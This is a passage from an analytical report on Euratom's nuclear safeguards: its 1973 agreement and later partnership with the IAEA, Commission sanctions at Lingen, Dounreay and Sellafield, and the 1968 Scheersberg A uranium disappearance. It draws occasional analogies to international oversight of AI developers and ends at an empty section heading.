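Negotiations on the agreement opened in November 1971 and took seven rounds. The parties signed it in Brussels on 5 April 1973. By then Denmark and Ireland had joined the Community, bringing the number of states to seven. Fischer's *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, written for the IAEA's own bulletin, reports that the agreement would bring more than half of the nuclear power plants in countries without nuclear weapons under the treaty's safeguards. The agreement, which the IAEA publishes as INFCIRC/193, took effect only in February 1977 because all the states had to ratify it and Euratom had to rewrite its 1959 rules for operators. The new regulation changed what every European operator had to report. It came into force in January 1977, according to the European Commission's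 *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)519* (1977).

### What each body does under the agreement

Article 3 of the *1973 Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands* contains the compromise. The IAEA applies its safeguards to verify the "findings of the Community's system of safeguards", a role close to that of Fisher's outside accountant, but its verification must also include "independent measurements and observations". The IAEA must take due account of how effective Euratom's system is, and both bodies must avoid unnecessary duplication. The article does not define how much duplication is necessary, and the two bodies spent the next twenty years working that out.

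A Protocol attached to the agreement divides the work:

| Task | The Commission | The IAEA | Protocol article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant design | Collects the information from operators | Examines it jointly with the Commission | 2, 3 |
| Accounts | Collects operators' reports, keeps central accounts, checks and analyses them | Receives inventory change reports every month, and stock listings and balances after each stocktaking | 6–8 |
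| Choosing inspections | Supplies a list of the items it plans to inspect | Decides which inspections to attend | 17 |
| Inspections | Carries them out | Observes where that is enough, and otherwise does its own checks | 14 |
| Samples | Takes them from randomly chosen batches | Normally takes its own from the same batches | 22 |
| Results | Sends working papers from joint visits and reports on all its other inspections | Uses them in its verification | 21 |

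For the IAEA, the Commission does the job that a national authority does elsewhere. European companies send their monthly accounts to the Commission, not to the IAEA. Euratom's members gave the IAEA a single, checked set of accounts covering several countries, together with access to the plants in those accounts. A worldwide body that wanted direct reports from firms would therefore be asking for something that even Euratom's members did not give the IAEA.

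When the Commission checks operators' reports, it could in theory remove evidence that the IAEA ought to see. One protection is that inspectors audit each plant's own books and compare them with the reports they have received. A figure altered between the plant and the IAEA would not match the operator's records.

Under the agreement, the IAEA considers whether a plant's operator is "functionally independent" of the authority that keeps the official accounts when it decides how much inspection the plant needs. Where a government owns the plant and runs the accounting system, the IAEA has reason to inspect more. Euratom's inspectors answer to neither the operator nor its government, so Fischer argued that the IAEA could, and had to, count this independence in Euratom's favour.

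That credit took the form of a limit on inspections. For each plant, the two bodies calculate in advance how many days of inspection each will carry out, and under Article 13 of the Protocol these estimates are normally the maximum. The limit binds the IAEA only as long as Euratom continues to supply reports and up-to-date plant information, coordinate its visits and carry out its own share of the inspections.

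The IAEA and Euratom carry out inspections simultaneously, and IAEA inspectors are present at some of Euratom's. They observe Euratom's inspectors whenever that achieves the IAEA's purpose. The two bodies set out any other checks they can foresee in a written arrangement for the plant. In unforeseen circumstances, IAEA inspectors may act on their own where they find it essential and urgent, so they are not limited to observing.

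### How a few samples can check many

Fischer described the sampling as a "thin" IAEA layer on top of Euratom's "fatter" one. Suppose Euratom takes 300 samples from a plant and the IAEA takes duplicates of 30 at random. If someone had falsified the results for 30 of the 300 samples, the IAEA would have about a 96 per cent chance of holding a duplicate of at least one of them. The IAEA could therefore find widespread falsification by analysing a tenth as many samples as Euratom.

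If someone had falsified only three results, the chance of catching at least one would fall to about 27 per cent. The IAEA's limited duplicate sampling is therefore much less likely to detect a few well-chosen alterations, and a few matter more when each item holds plutonium than when it holds low-enriched uranium. Under the agreement, the IAEA accounts for this by concentrating on material that could readily be made into a weapon. The calculation also assumes that nobody knows in advance which samples the IAEA will duplicate, so the IAEA and Euratom have to agree beforehand on a method of random selection that neither the operator nor Euratom can influence.

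### Secrets and disputes

Several provisions address the fear of industrial espionage. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it may not pass what it learns to other states. It also needs the consent of the Community and the states before it sends a particular inspector. The Community can reject a proposed inspector and ask for another, so it could turn away a Soviet inspector without challenging inspection itself. If repeated refusals impeded inspections, the IAEA's director general could take the matter to its Board of Governors. These rules are a practical answer to Perrin's complaint, though the right to refuse inspectors somewhat weakens the idea that an international inspector has no nationality.

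Under Article 8(c), the Community can ask IAEA staff to examine particularly sensitive plant designs on Community premises instead of receiving copies. The Community decides which designs are that sensitive, and the IAEA must be prepared to agree to the request. The Community must keep the documents readily available so that IAEA staff can look at them again. This is less convenient than holding copies in Vienna, but the IAEA keeps the right to see the designs. An AI developer that refused to send technical details abroad might let an international body's staff read them at the offices of a regulator it already dealt with.

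Disagreements go to a Liaison Committee of Commission and IAEA officials. It must meet at least once a year, and junior officials meet more often to discuss individual plants. If the IAEA believes Euratom has not met the conditions for the inspection ceiling, the committee must meet as soon as possible and can propose changing the estimates. It cannot impose a solution on either body. The IAEA does not have to wait for the committee when the agreement calls for urgent action.

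### Two inspectors for one job

The agreement proved hard to put into practice. The European Commission (1979) described "delicate compromises" reached after long and difficult discussions with the IAEA. One was the joint team, in which inspectors from both bodies worked side by side. The original method for calculating inspection effort no longer matched what the teams did, and the Commission feared that updating it would reopen the compromises. At other plants, IAEA inspectors watched Euratom's inspectors work, an arrangement officials called the observation regime.

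Neither method saved much work. When one inspector watches another weigh a drum, two people have travelled to the plant for one measurement. *Safeguards in the European Union*, by the IAEA officials Thorstensen and Chitumbo, gives figures in person-days of inspection, each of which is a day when one inspector has access to a plant for up to eight hours. Around 1990 the IAEA used about 3,000 person-days a year in Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon states. Half went to three fuel factories: 650 and about 400 at two plants making fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium, and 450 at one using only uranium. The 450 person-days at the uranium plant are equivalent to more than one IAEA inspector there every day of the year, in addition to Euratom's own staff.

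The IAEA's and Euratom's laboratory work also overlapped. The IAEA took more than 300 samples in the Euratom countries in 1990, and Thorstensen and Chitumbo assume that Euratom took at least as many. About half the total would have been enough. The two organisations were also developing different video surveillance systems.

The Commission and the IAEA reviewed their inspections together in 1991. The abstract of *How Euratom Evaluates Five Years New Partnership Approach IAEA* (1997) reports that they found a high level of duplication and far more inspection than the IAEA carried out in comparable places elsewhere. The IAEA was therefore concentrating its inspectors in countries that already had another inspectorate. For fifteen years, the regional system led to too much outside inspection, rather than too little as Euratom's critics had feared.

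### The New Partnership Approach

On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed the New Partnership Approach. It replaced the observation regime and the joint teams with a principle called "one job, one person". A single inspector does each task, both organisations use the result, and quality checks allow each to rely on it. Inspectors in joint teams had often worked this way informally, so the agreement partly made existing practice official.

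Blix had to persuade the IAEA's other members that the arrangement with Euratom was not self-inspection. He told the Board in June 1992 that an arrangement "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks" would be unacceptable, and that the IAEA had to have all the information it needed and draw its own conclusions.

At ordinary power reactors, Euratom and the IAEA agreed on one full check of the stock each year and three shorter visits at quarterly intervals. A single inspector from either organisation could carry out a shorter visit. Euratom's staff could install and remove the sealed cameras, which carried devices to show where they had been, and officials from both organisations reviewed the recordings together in Luxembourg. The IAEA could rely on cameras that Euratom had handled because it could check the cameras and saw the recordings. Elsewhere, the two organisations began to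 share laboratories, research and inspector training, and to replace inspectors with instruments where they could.

| Plant or area | IAEA person-days a year before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium fuel factory in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| First mixed-oxide fuel factory | 650 | 330 |
| Second mixed-oxide fuel factory | 410 | 290 |
| All of Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon states | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

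The New Partnership Approach accounted for only part of the 60 per cent fall in inspection person-days. Two large plants had also shut down, and the first mixed-oxide factory was not fully operating. The German uranium factory is better evidence of the approach's effect, because Thorstensen and Chitumbo attribute its reduction to fewer visits and to sending one inspector instead of several. Fischer, writing a few years later, put the fall in the number of IAEA inspections at nearly 25 per cent. Both this and the 60 per cent figure can be right, since sending one inspector instead of three reduces person-days but not the number of inspections.

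The IAEA no longer needed as many inspectors, so it moved some to the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union, where the need was probably greater. Operators also benefited from having fewer inspectors in their plants and a common set of procedures, which reduced conflicting demands from the two inspectorates. These savings depended on Euratom having its own laboratories, instruments and experienced staff. A regional body that only forwarded reports would have had no such resources to share, and the IAEA would have had to do nearly all the checking itself.

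In the 2000s the Commission tried to cut its own inspections and rely more on audits of operators' accounting systems. Auditors check whether a firm's procedures are likely to produce correct accounts, while inspectors check whether the uranium is in its recorded location. The plan also affected the IAEA, because the 1973 Protocol limits the IAEA's work on the condition that Euratom carries out its agreed share. If the Commission had withdrawn inspectors without the IAEA's agreement, the IAEA could have pressed for more inspections of its own, and operators might have seen little reduction. The Commission kept its inspectorate, which still planned and carried out inspections (European Commission, 2006).

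### Declarations that governments make themselves

All of this work concerned material that operators had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had an extensive nuclear weapons programme that IAEA safeguards had missed. North Korea caused further problems for safeguards. According to an article published by the IAEA, improving checks at declared facilities could achieve little more, and the agency needed more information and wider access to find hidden activities.

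The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which countries conclude in addition to their ordinary safeguards agreements. It came into force in the EU in 2004. Under it, a country must tell the IAEA about some activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for uranium enrichment centrifuges and doing certain research on the nuclear fuel cycle.

The Additional Protocol requires declarations about equipment and research, which did not fit Euratom's system of operators reporting nuclear material to the Commission. A workshop that makes centrifuge parts may hold no uranium, so it has no material balance area and no stock to report. The Additional Protocol therefore left some declarations to the member states, whose governments have to find the relevant firms and research institutes and send their information to the IAEA. The EU now uses direct reporting for nuclear material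 and state-based reporting for some related equipment and research.

This division adds to the doubt about using Euratom as a model for declaring chips. The Additional Protocol gave these subjects to governments because the Commission's existing powers were tied to nuclear material, and a new treaty could divide them differently. Still, when the EU's members had to extend reporting beyond uranium and plutonium, they did not expand the Commission's role to cover all the new reporting.

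### Cooperation in 2025 and 2026

The New Partnership Approach is still in use. Euratom (2025) told the IAEA's General Conference in September 2025 that joint inspections and common instruments were central to its work with the agency. By then, Euratom's on-site laboratory at the French reprocessing plant at La Hague had been making independent measurements for 25 years.

The two bodies have also been designing safeguards together for Finland's spent-fuel repository and its canister plant. They have to agree before operations start because inspectors cannot easily recheck a canister once it is buried in rock, whereas they can return to a fuel factory the next year and reweigh a doubtful drum. If the IAEA doubted one of Euratom's measurements after burial, the two might have no practical way to settle the disagreement.

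Since Iraq, the IAEA has tried to assess a country's nuclear activities as a whole instead of judging each declared plant separately. Under its State-level Concept, it plans its work around the particular country. The European Union supported this approach in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, delivered to the IAEA's Board in June 2026, and asked for more information as the IAEA developed it.

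Euratom keeps its accounts largely without regard to national borders, but the IAEA assesses EU countries separately. To assess Germany or Belgium, it has to combine part of the Commission's accounts with what each government declares under the Additional Protocol. Neither source is enough alone, because the Commission cannot vouch for a workshop that holds no uranium, and the government does not send the IAEA the monthly accounts.

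The strongest result a country can receive is the "broader conclusion", which also covers the absence of undeclared material and activities. It requires an Additional Protocol. The IAEA drew this conclusion for 75 states in its report for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63 that had the necessary agreements. In Ukraine, the IAEA found nothing to suggest a proliferation concern and drew its usual safeguards conclusion, but it could not draw the broader one because the war prevented inspectors from verifying some of the material that Ukraine had previously declared.

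Neither EU statement mentions an IAEA complaint about late or inaccurate Euratom data. This is only weak evidence that the IAEA made no complaint, since EU diplomats had no reason to publicize one in Vienna.

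## Two companies punished for bad accounts: Lingen and Sellafield

When an operator's accounts are wrong, the Commission can punish the operator directly, without showing that anyone took nuclear material. In 1990 it placed a German fuel factory at Lingen under outside administration after the factory sent uranium to the United States by mistake. In 2004 it ordered the British government to deal with a storage pond at Sellafield, Britain's largest nuclear site, and in 2006 it formally warned the company that ran the site about its accounting.

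### Powers over firms and governments

The Commission's enforcement powers are in Articles 81 to 83 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*. Under Article 81, inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need to check nuclear material. The Commission must consult a government before an inspector's first visit to the country, but not before that inspector's later visits. The government may send its own officials along, as long as they don't delay the inspection.

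If a company refuses an inspection and the Commission seeks a court order, the President of the EU's Court of Justice must decide within three days. When delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and ask for the President's approval afterwards.

Inspectors must report any infringement to the Commission. Under Article 82, the Commission can then direct the member state to end the infringement by a set date. If the government misses the deadline, the Commission or any other member state concerned can take the matter straight to the Court, without the formal opinion and reply that normally come first.

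Article 83 deals with the firm itself and lists four sanctions, starting with the mildest:

- a warning
- the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance
- up to four months under the administration of a person or board that the Commission and the member state choose together
- the withdrawal of some or all of the firm's nuclear material

The list contains no fine, although the Commission can fine AI companies under the EU AI Act. A warning does little to a firm beyond embarrassing it, and the second sanction, withdrawing special benefits, has no effect on a firm that receives none. The third sanction puts outsiders into the company, and the fourth could close a plant. The Commission therefore has no moderate penalty for an offence that is too serious for a warning but does not justify a takeover.

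An appeal against any of these sanctions suspends it, although appeals under the Treaty do not normally have this effect. The Court can still order immediate enforcement if the Commission or a member state concerned asks for it. National governments must ensure that firms comply with the sanctions and, where necessary, correct the infringement.

### Uranium in the empty containers

Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH employed about 200 people at its fuel factory in Lingen, in north-west Germany. It received uranium from its American parent company in Richland, Washington, and sent the empty transport containers back. It had received more than 350 consignments since 1979, and the Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) notes that the company had never before made a mistake like the one in May 1990.

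The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* traces the mistake day by day. On 8 May, staff moved a pallet carrying two containers to take out a box of uranium pellets, then left the pallet outside, near the store for empty containers, and forgot about it. The three boxes still in the containers held 147 kilograms of uranium oxide, about a third of it enriched to 2.7 per cent and the rest to 3.95 per cent.

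Three days later, another employee loaded the pallet onto an ordinary goods lorry with a shipment of 72 empty containers. The employee in charge noticed labels warning of radioactive material, but assumed the containers were empty because of where they stood, and replaced the warnings with labels marking them as empty. The lorry reached Luxembourg airport that evening. A cargo plane took the uranium to Seattle on 12 May, and it arrived in Richland by road on 15 May.

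Staff in Richland found the uranium during a routine radiation check and told Lingen the same day. The seals showed that nobody had opened the boxes. Lingen informed the Commission's safeguards directorate on 16 May and Euratom's supply agency on 17 May.

The uranium posed little danger. It contained roughly 4.6 kilograms of uranium-235, about 6 per cent of the IAEA's significant quantity for uranium at this enrichment, and went to a fuel company in a country that already had nuclear weapons. The company and the Commission agreed that the journey had never put staff or the environment at risk from radiation.

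The shipment was also small under Euratom's own rules. It came to about 0.17 effective kilograms, and the general regulation required advance notice only for exports above one effective kilogram. Failing to give notice was still an infringement because the particular safeguard provisions that the Commission had written for the Lingen plant extended the duty to smaller exports. The company had also broken the general rules on recording stock, because for four days its books listed uranium as being in Germany while it was on its way to Washington.

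The European Commission accepted that this was an accident and not a diversion. Its evidence included the plant's annual stocktaking, in which the books and the stock differed by about 0.1 per cent of the stock. It still treated the infringement as serious, arguing that the rules were essential to safeguards, that it attached particular importance to controlling exports, and that someone could very easily enrich the uranium further. The last argument is weak, because further enrichment requires an enrichment plant and is possible with almost any reactor fuel. The Commission had a better reason, which was that the company had no back-up check and Lingen planned to keep sending containers to Richland regularly. The company also found out about the loss only because somebody else told it.

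### Four months under administration

The Commission heard the company in Brussels on 13 July and announced its decision on 1 August. It considered a warning too mild. It wanted the company to have clear written procedures, and concluded that only administration could guarantee that staff would follow them.

The German government agreed to the administrators in a letter of 15 August. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 August 1990* (1990) put Etienne Van der Stricht in charge, with two deputies, from 21 August to 21 December. They could enter every office, read every document and give any instruction to managers or staff, but only on safeguards. They had to check the company's internal rules, amend them if necessary and supervise how staff applied them. The company kept control of its production and sales.

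The main project during those months was a computerised monitoring system, which the company was to set up with the administrators. The Commission considered the system's results decisive for the administrators' final report. The company replied that the system mattered less than the Commission claimed and would have been running from October 1990.

By then the company had made other changes. Officials from the environment ministry of Lower Saxony, the German state where Lingen lies, visited the plant on 29 May, two weeks after the discovery. They ordered tighter security, and the company complied at once. It also decided to mark emptied boxes and to check for radiation whenever staff loaded empty containers. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 52* (1993) dates the company's reorganisation of container handling to 1 August. The Commission chose its sanction that same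 day, nine weeks after the ministry had ordered tighter security.

The company asked the Court on 6 October to annul both Commission decisions. The appeal automatically suspended the administration, and the Commission did not apply for immediate enforcement until mid-November. The Court granted it on 7 December, two weeks before the administrators were due to leave. The legal suspension had lasted 62 of the administration's 122 days. The suspension apparently made little practical difference, because the company told the Court that it did not object to the administrators staying until the end, but a hostile company could have shut them out for half their term.

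The Court ruled on the appeal itself on 21 January 1993, more than two years after the administrators had left. The company made three arguments and lost on all of them, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reports:

| The company's argument | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| An unintentional export caused by a simple error was not a serious violation | Any failure to meet the reporting rules violates Article 79 and can lead to a sanction. This one kept the Commission from knowing the plant's book stock at all times |
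| The infringement had ended before the Commission imposed the sanction | Article 83 does not distinguish between past and continuing infringements |
| The sanction was disproportionate, because the Commission could have sent inspectors and the company had already corrected its procedures | Administrators can impose instructions against management's will, and inspectors who only verify the accounts cannot |

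The company added that its cooperation had made administration unnecessary, and that the administrators had only made some recommendations. The Court answered that nobody had established that the Commission would have found the company's own improvements fully satisfactory without the sanction. Any firm would struggle to prove this, because it depends on what the Commission would have thought in circumstances that never arose. The test gives the Commission wide discretion, so a firm cannot count on avoiding a sanction by admitting a problem and fixing it quickly.

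The judgment established that the Commission can discipline a firm for careless accounting alone, even if the firm meant no harm and has already stopped. But Lingen was easy to discipline because it admitted the facts, the remedy was cheap, and the German government agreed to the administrators within two weeks.

### A pond that inspectors could not check

Sellafield, on the coast of north-west England, has stored and reprocessed used nuclear fuel since the 1950s. One of its oldest buildings, B30, is an open-air pond for used fuel from Britain's first generation of power stations. Fuel corroded in the water and left a layer of radioactive sludge. Poor visibility and high radiation kept inspectors from checking what was there. The operator could not account for the material properly either, so nobody could count the stock with confidence, whereas the company at Lingen had mislaid three boxes.

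In 2004 the Commission used Article 82 to issue a directive to the United Kingdom about the continuing infringements at Sellafield. The government had until 1 June to supply a plan for the pond. British Nuclear Fuels, the state-owned company that ran the site, provided the information, but the Commission rejected it. In early September the Commission decided to take Britain to the Court.

Mahony's *Commission to take UK to court over Sellafield* quotes energy commissioner Loyola de Palacio as saying the plan had "no clear timetable, no detail" and no money. De Palacio also complained that Britain had made many commitments since 2000 and kept none of them. If that was accurate, the Commission had waited about four years before using its formal powers.

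The Commission had also objected that the plan lacked adequate financing arrangements and details of the licences the work would need from Britain's nuclear safety regulator. EU Referendum (2004), a blog hostile to the EU, argued that these matters lay outside the Commission's remit and called the case a power grab over nuclear safety. The blog's argument has some legal basis, because Article 84 confines the Commission's powers to the purposes of safeguards, and the Commission had announced the court action under the heading of nuclear safety.

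However, Article 82 lets the Commission demand "all measures necessary" to end an infringement. Inspectors could not check the fuel until someone had paid for equipment to reach it and the safety regulator had allowed the work. A plan without money or licences gave the Commission little reason to expect the infringement to end. The Commission could reasonably ask about funding and licences without claiming the right to set the budget or grant the licences.

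Six years after announcing the court action, the Commission still had not filed a case, possibly because the British government had found some of the money. The government was transferring most of British Nuclear Fuels' sites and liabilities to a new public body, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, and had promised to cover a shortfall of up to £2 billion. The Commission approved this state aid in April 2006. The threat of court may have helped to obtain the funding, but it is hard to say how much, because Britain had its own reasons to clean up Sellafield.

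It made practical sense for the Commission to target the state in the Sellafield case. At Lingen, administrators could tell the staff to put a radiation check at the loading bay, and the staff could do it the same week. Sellafield's managers could not have emptied B30 in four months, even if instructed to, because the work needed public money and safety licences that only British authorities could provide.

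### The THORP leak and the 2006 warning

Sellafield's newer reprocessing plant, THORP, dissolved used fuel in acid to separate the uranium and plutonium. In April 2005 the operator sent a camera into a sealed cell and found that a broken pipe had been leaking for about nine months. Around 83 cubic metres of liquid had collected on the cell floor, containing some 20 tonnes of uranium and 160 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA defines 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one weapon, so the liquid contained enough for about 20.

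The concrete cell and its steel lining had contained the liquid, and the operator later pumped it back into the plant's tanks. The company's own safeguards staff had helped uncover the leak by reporting that the figures for material entering and leaving the cell did not match. Their accounts took months to reveal the problem.

The European Commission (2006) announced a formal warning to the operator, by then called British Nuclear Group Sellafield, on 15 February 2006. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006* (2006) covers only the accounting and reporting procedures at Sellafield, "including but not limited to the THORP plant". It does not mention the leak, so the published text does not support reading the warning as a punishment for it. The decision also gives no quantities and does not find that any material was lost or diverted.

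The decision lists breaches of the 1976 safeguards regulation and of the corresponding articles in the regulation that replaced it on 20 March 2005, so the Commission was complaining about faults that began before the operator discovered the leak. Some of these faults may explain why the leak went unnoticed for so long, while others may be unrelated to it. The leak probably drew attention to THORP's accounts, but the offence was the state of the accounts across the site.

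The warning required the operator to show that it had corrected the faults and could keep improving its accounting, and later that the corrections had worked. The operator had to report to the Commission at each stage, and the Commission could take further legal action if either report was inadequate. The official text leaves out the deadlines, but The Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'* gives them as four months for the corrections and six more for proof that they worked. The Commission said in a statement that the warning did not concern nuclear safety, a distinction it had blurred in 2004.

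The Commission handled the announcement clumsily. The operator told reporters it could not respond to the criticisms because it had not yet received the warning, and the decision gives the date of notification as 17 February, two days after the press release. The period for making corrections began only when the Commission published the decision. If that meant publication in the EU's *Official Journal*, it began on 19 September, seven months after the warning.

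The operator challenged the warning in court on 25 April, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2006). As the Treaty is worded, the appeal suspended the warning, even though a warning is the mildest sanction. The court removed the case from its register in November 2009 without giving a judgment, so no court decided whether the Commission's criticisms were justified.

The only fine came in October 2006, when a British court ordered the operator to pay £500,000 for breaking the conditions of its site licence. The national safety regulator had prosecuted the operator over the leak itself, under British safety law, which allowed financial penalties, unlike Euratom's rules.

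### Three sanctions since 1959

The Commission has used Article 83 at least three times. The other known case, between Lingen and Sellafield, concerned the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority's site at Dounreay in northern Scotland, where a plant recovered uranium from ash, scrap and other residues of fuel production.

After a stocktaking in March 1991, Euratom inspectors told the operator that it was moving uranium without recording the transfers. The operator modified the plant in August, but the unrecorded transfers continued. A second stocktaking in November showed an unacceptably large amount of material unaccounted for. The operator shut the plant down on 4 December and set up an inquiry.

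Bad bookkeeping explained most of the gap. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992) lists uranium left out of the November count, unmeasured uranium in tanks and solvent, and undeclared transfers to the waste plant. After the operator washed out the plant and counted again, the remaining discrepancy was not significantly different from zero. The Commission issued a warning and required two reports, one at least two weeks before the plant resumed normal operation and the other within a month afterwards.

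| Year | Addressed to | Problem | Measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Advanced Nuclear Fuels, Lingen | Undeclared export of 147 kg of uranium oxide | Four months' administration | The firm cooperated, then lost its appeal in 1993 |
| 1992 | UK Atomic Energy Authority, Dounreay | Unrecorded transfers and poor measurements | Warning | The operator had to report before and after restarting |
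| 2004 | United Kingdom | Material at Sellafield that nobody could properly account for or inspect | Directive under Article 82 | The Commission decided to sue but had not done so by late 2010 |
| 2006 | British Nuclear Group Sellafield | Inadequate accounting and reporting | Warning | The firm appealed, and the case ended without a judgment |

The Commission numbered the Lingen file 001 and the Dounreay file 002, which suggests that it had punished nobody in the first thirty years of Euratom safeguards. Even if a few other cases exist, the total would still be low for a system that now covers about 700 installations.

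One explanation is that operators mostly obey the rules, and the cases give this some support. The Commission found no diversion in any of them, and at Lingen and Dounreay the operators reported the problem themselves. Lingen had also gone eleven years without a similar mistake. An inspectorate that receives monthly accounts and visits regularly can correct many errors before they become serious, and a firm that expects to deal with the same inspectors for decades has good reason to cooperate.

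The other explanation is that the Commission is reluctant to punish. At Dounreay, inspectors had complained about unrecorded transfers a year before the warning, and the operator kept making them. At Sellafield, according to de Palacio, broken commitments went back to 2000. At both sites the Commission knew about infringements long before it took formal action, so the number of sanctions is a very poor measure of how often firms break the rules.

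Reluctance seems the better explanation at Sellafield. Elsewhere, the Commission probably relied on informal correction and used sanctions when that failed or when a mistake was too visible to ignore. The number of infringements that inspectors report each year, and how long operators take to correct them, would be much better evidence than three sanctions.

The sanctions are also hard to reconcile with the seriousness of the offences. Lingen made one mistake, reported it within a day and received the heaviest of the three penalties. Dounreay's operator modified its plant after the inspectors' findings but continued to make unrecorded transfers, and it received a warning. The European Commission explained that Dounreay's plant was already shut, so there was no immediate danger of a repeat, and that recovering uranium from mixed scrap was technically difficult. Lingen was still shipping containers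 every few weeks. These are real differences, but the Commission could have given Lingen a warning with conditions, as it later did in Britain.

Lingen was a private company, while the two British operators were state-owned. Three cases are too few to show that the Commission goes easier on state-owned firms, but Article 83 gives it a reason to. The Commission must choose administrators jointly with the government that has jurisdiction over the firm. At Sellafield, that government also owned the operator, so it could have blocked any administrator it disliked. The Commission could not realistically have withdrawn the nuclear material from B30 either, because nobody had yet found a way to get it out.

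## Two gaps: the uranium lost in 1968 and material reserved for defence

At Lingen, Dounreay and Sellafield, the operators had kept poor accounts, but nobody had tried to take the nuclear material. In 1968, about 200 tonnes of uranium left Antwerp for Italy and never arrived, because the buyer had lied about where it was going. Operators also legally leave other material out of their declarations, because the Euratom Treaty exempts material being processed for defence or held in military stores.

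### The voyage of the Scheersberg A

On 29 March 1968 a small West German chemical firm called Asmara Chemie signed a contract to buy 200 tons of yellowcake, a crude uranium concentrate, for $3.7 million. The seller was a Belgian mining company, Société Générale des Minerais. According to TIME's *Uranium*, a 1977 investigation, Asmara had no record of buying uranium before.

Yellowcake needs much more processing before it can be used in a bomb, and an American expert told the magazine that it was a "very low level mineral". But a reactor can turn some of the uranium into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can then separate. If the 200 tonnes was the weight of the oxide, the ship carried about 170 tonnes of uranium, or about 17 times the IAEA's significant quantity of 10 tonnes for natural uranium.

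Asmara first named Chimagar, a Moroccan company that processed seaweed, as the recipient. A Chimagar executive later called the idea that it would receive the uranium laughable. Morocco was outside the common market, so the shipment would have needed a special permit. In August 1968 Asmara and the seller amended the contract and told the Community that the uranium would go to SAICA, a paint company in Milan. According to TIME, the new plan was for SAICA to mix the uranium with another substance and send it back to Asmara in the same 560 drums.

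According to later press accounts, Euratom's supply staff in Brussels cleared the deal, not its safeguards inspectors. Asmara said it needed the uranium as a catalyst for making chemicals. An official asked Euratom's technical staff whether uranium could be used that way, and it could. Nobody checked whether Asmara, which worked from a few cramped rooms in Wiesbaden, had room to store 200 tonnes of it.

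The ship, the Scheersberg A, also had a new owner, Biscayne Traders, a Liberian company that was little more than a postal address and had existed only since 20 August. The ship left Antwerp for Genoa on 17 November. Fifteen days later it docked at Iskenderun in Turkey without the uranium.

### What Euratom could investigate

A few days after the ship sailed, Asmara telephoned SAICA, said it was mysteriously lost, and told the company to keep the $12,000 it had received for mixing equipment. Euratom apparently heard nothing from either company. About two months after the sailing, it asked SAICA in a routine check whether the uranium had arrived, and opened an inquiry when SAICA said it had not. Later accounts say Euratom needed seven months to be sure of the loss, partly because SAICA had not answered its letters. Both accounts can be true if Euratom first asked in January 1969 and got a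 clear answer only in the summer.

Euratom had no police powers, and after a few months it asked Western security forces for help, according to TIME. A West German investigation stopped soon after it began, without explanation. In the later accounts, Asmara said it had bought the uranium for a client who had changed the plan. Its lawyers refused to name the client, citing commercial confidentiality.

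The inspectors had more legal power than that exchange suggests. Under Article 81 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, they could have demanded Asmara's files, with a court order if necessary. The files might have identified the client, but Euratom could not have searched a ship in Turkey or questioned the people behind a Liberian company. Nor could it have used the Treaty's heaviest sanction, taking away a firm's nuclear material, because Asmara's was already gone.

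The public learned of the loss in April 1977, when Paul Leventhal, a former lawyer for a US Senate committee, described it at a conference in Salzburg, and Community officials then confirmed it. On 10 May, *Statement by Dr. Guido Brunner, Member of the Commission* (Brunner, 1977) answered a question from the Socialist Group in the European Parliament about the disappearance of the 200 tonnes.

Later press accounts attribute the long silence to embarrassment. They say the commissioners discussed the affair in private at the end of 1969, closed the file and decided to keep the loss secret. That explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, because several governments also knew and said nothing. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Senate Committee May Probe Missing Cargo of Uranium* cites an unnamed CIA official who said the agency knew the ship had vanished but took no further interest because neither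 the ship nor the cargo was American.

The Commission could keep the secret because nobody outside the Community had a right to see its accounts. The Treaty's safeguards chapter requires the Commission to inform the Council when it issues a directive to a member state over an infringement, but not to tell parliament or the public that uranium is missing. In 1968 the IAEA was not yet verifying Euratom's work, so it could not have noticed the loss.

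### How strong the evidence against Israel is

The contract, the ship's departure and its arrival without the cargo are well established. The Community's investigators found evidence that Asmara knew when it shipped the uranium that it would never reach Italy, although Leventhal described it as hijacked. The difference matters for safeguards because guards and locks protect against theft, and here the lawful owner was disposing of the material.

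The evidence that the uranium went to Israel is strong but indirect. TIME found company documents showing that Dan Ert was president of Biscayne Traders for more than a year, and Ert admitted in 1973 to being an Israeli intelligence agent. According to later press accounts, Ert, also known as Dan Aerbel, told Norwegian police that the ship had carried the uranium to Israel, then denied having confessed. Israel's atomic energy department said Israel had no connection with the disappearance.

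The National Security Archive's *The Israel-Argentina Yellowcake Connection* documents how Canadian intelligence discovered an Israeli purchase of yellowcake from Argentina in 1963 and 1964. American officials insisted that such sales needed safeguards, and Israeli officials were evasive about what they would do with the uranium. Israel therefore had good reason to hide its next purchase behind a private buyer, though the earlier deal doesn't prove what happened on the Scheersberg A.

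Other parts of the story are much less certain. The ship had scars on its hull, which TIME thought might have come from scraping another vessel while the crew transferred the drums at sea. The magazine's unnamed sources also said that the West German government had agreed to let Israel disguise the purchase as a private deal, in return for access to an Israeli process for separating uranium. Officials in Bonn would neither confirm nor deny this. The abandoned German investigation fits this account, but a government could also have stopped it only to avoid a scandal.

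### The same voyage under today's rules

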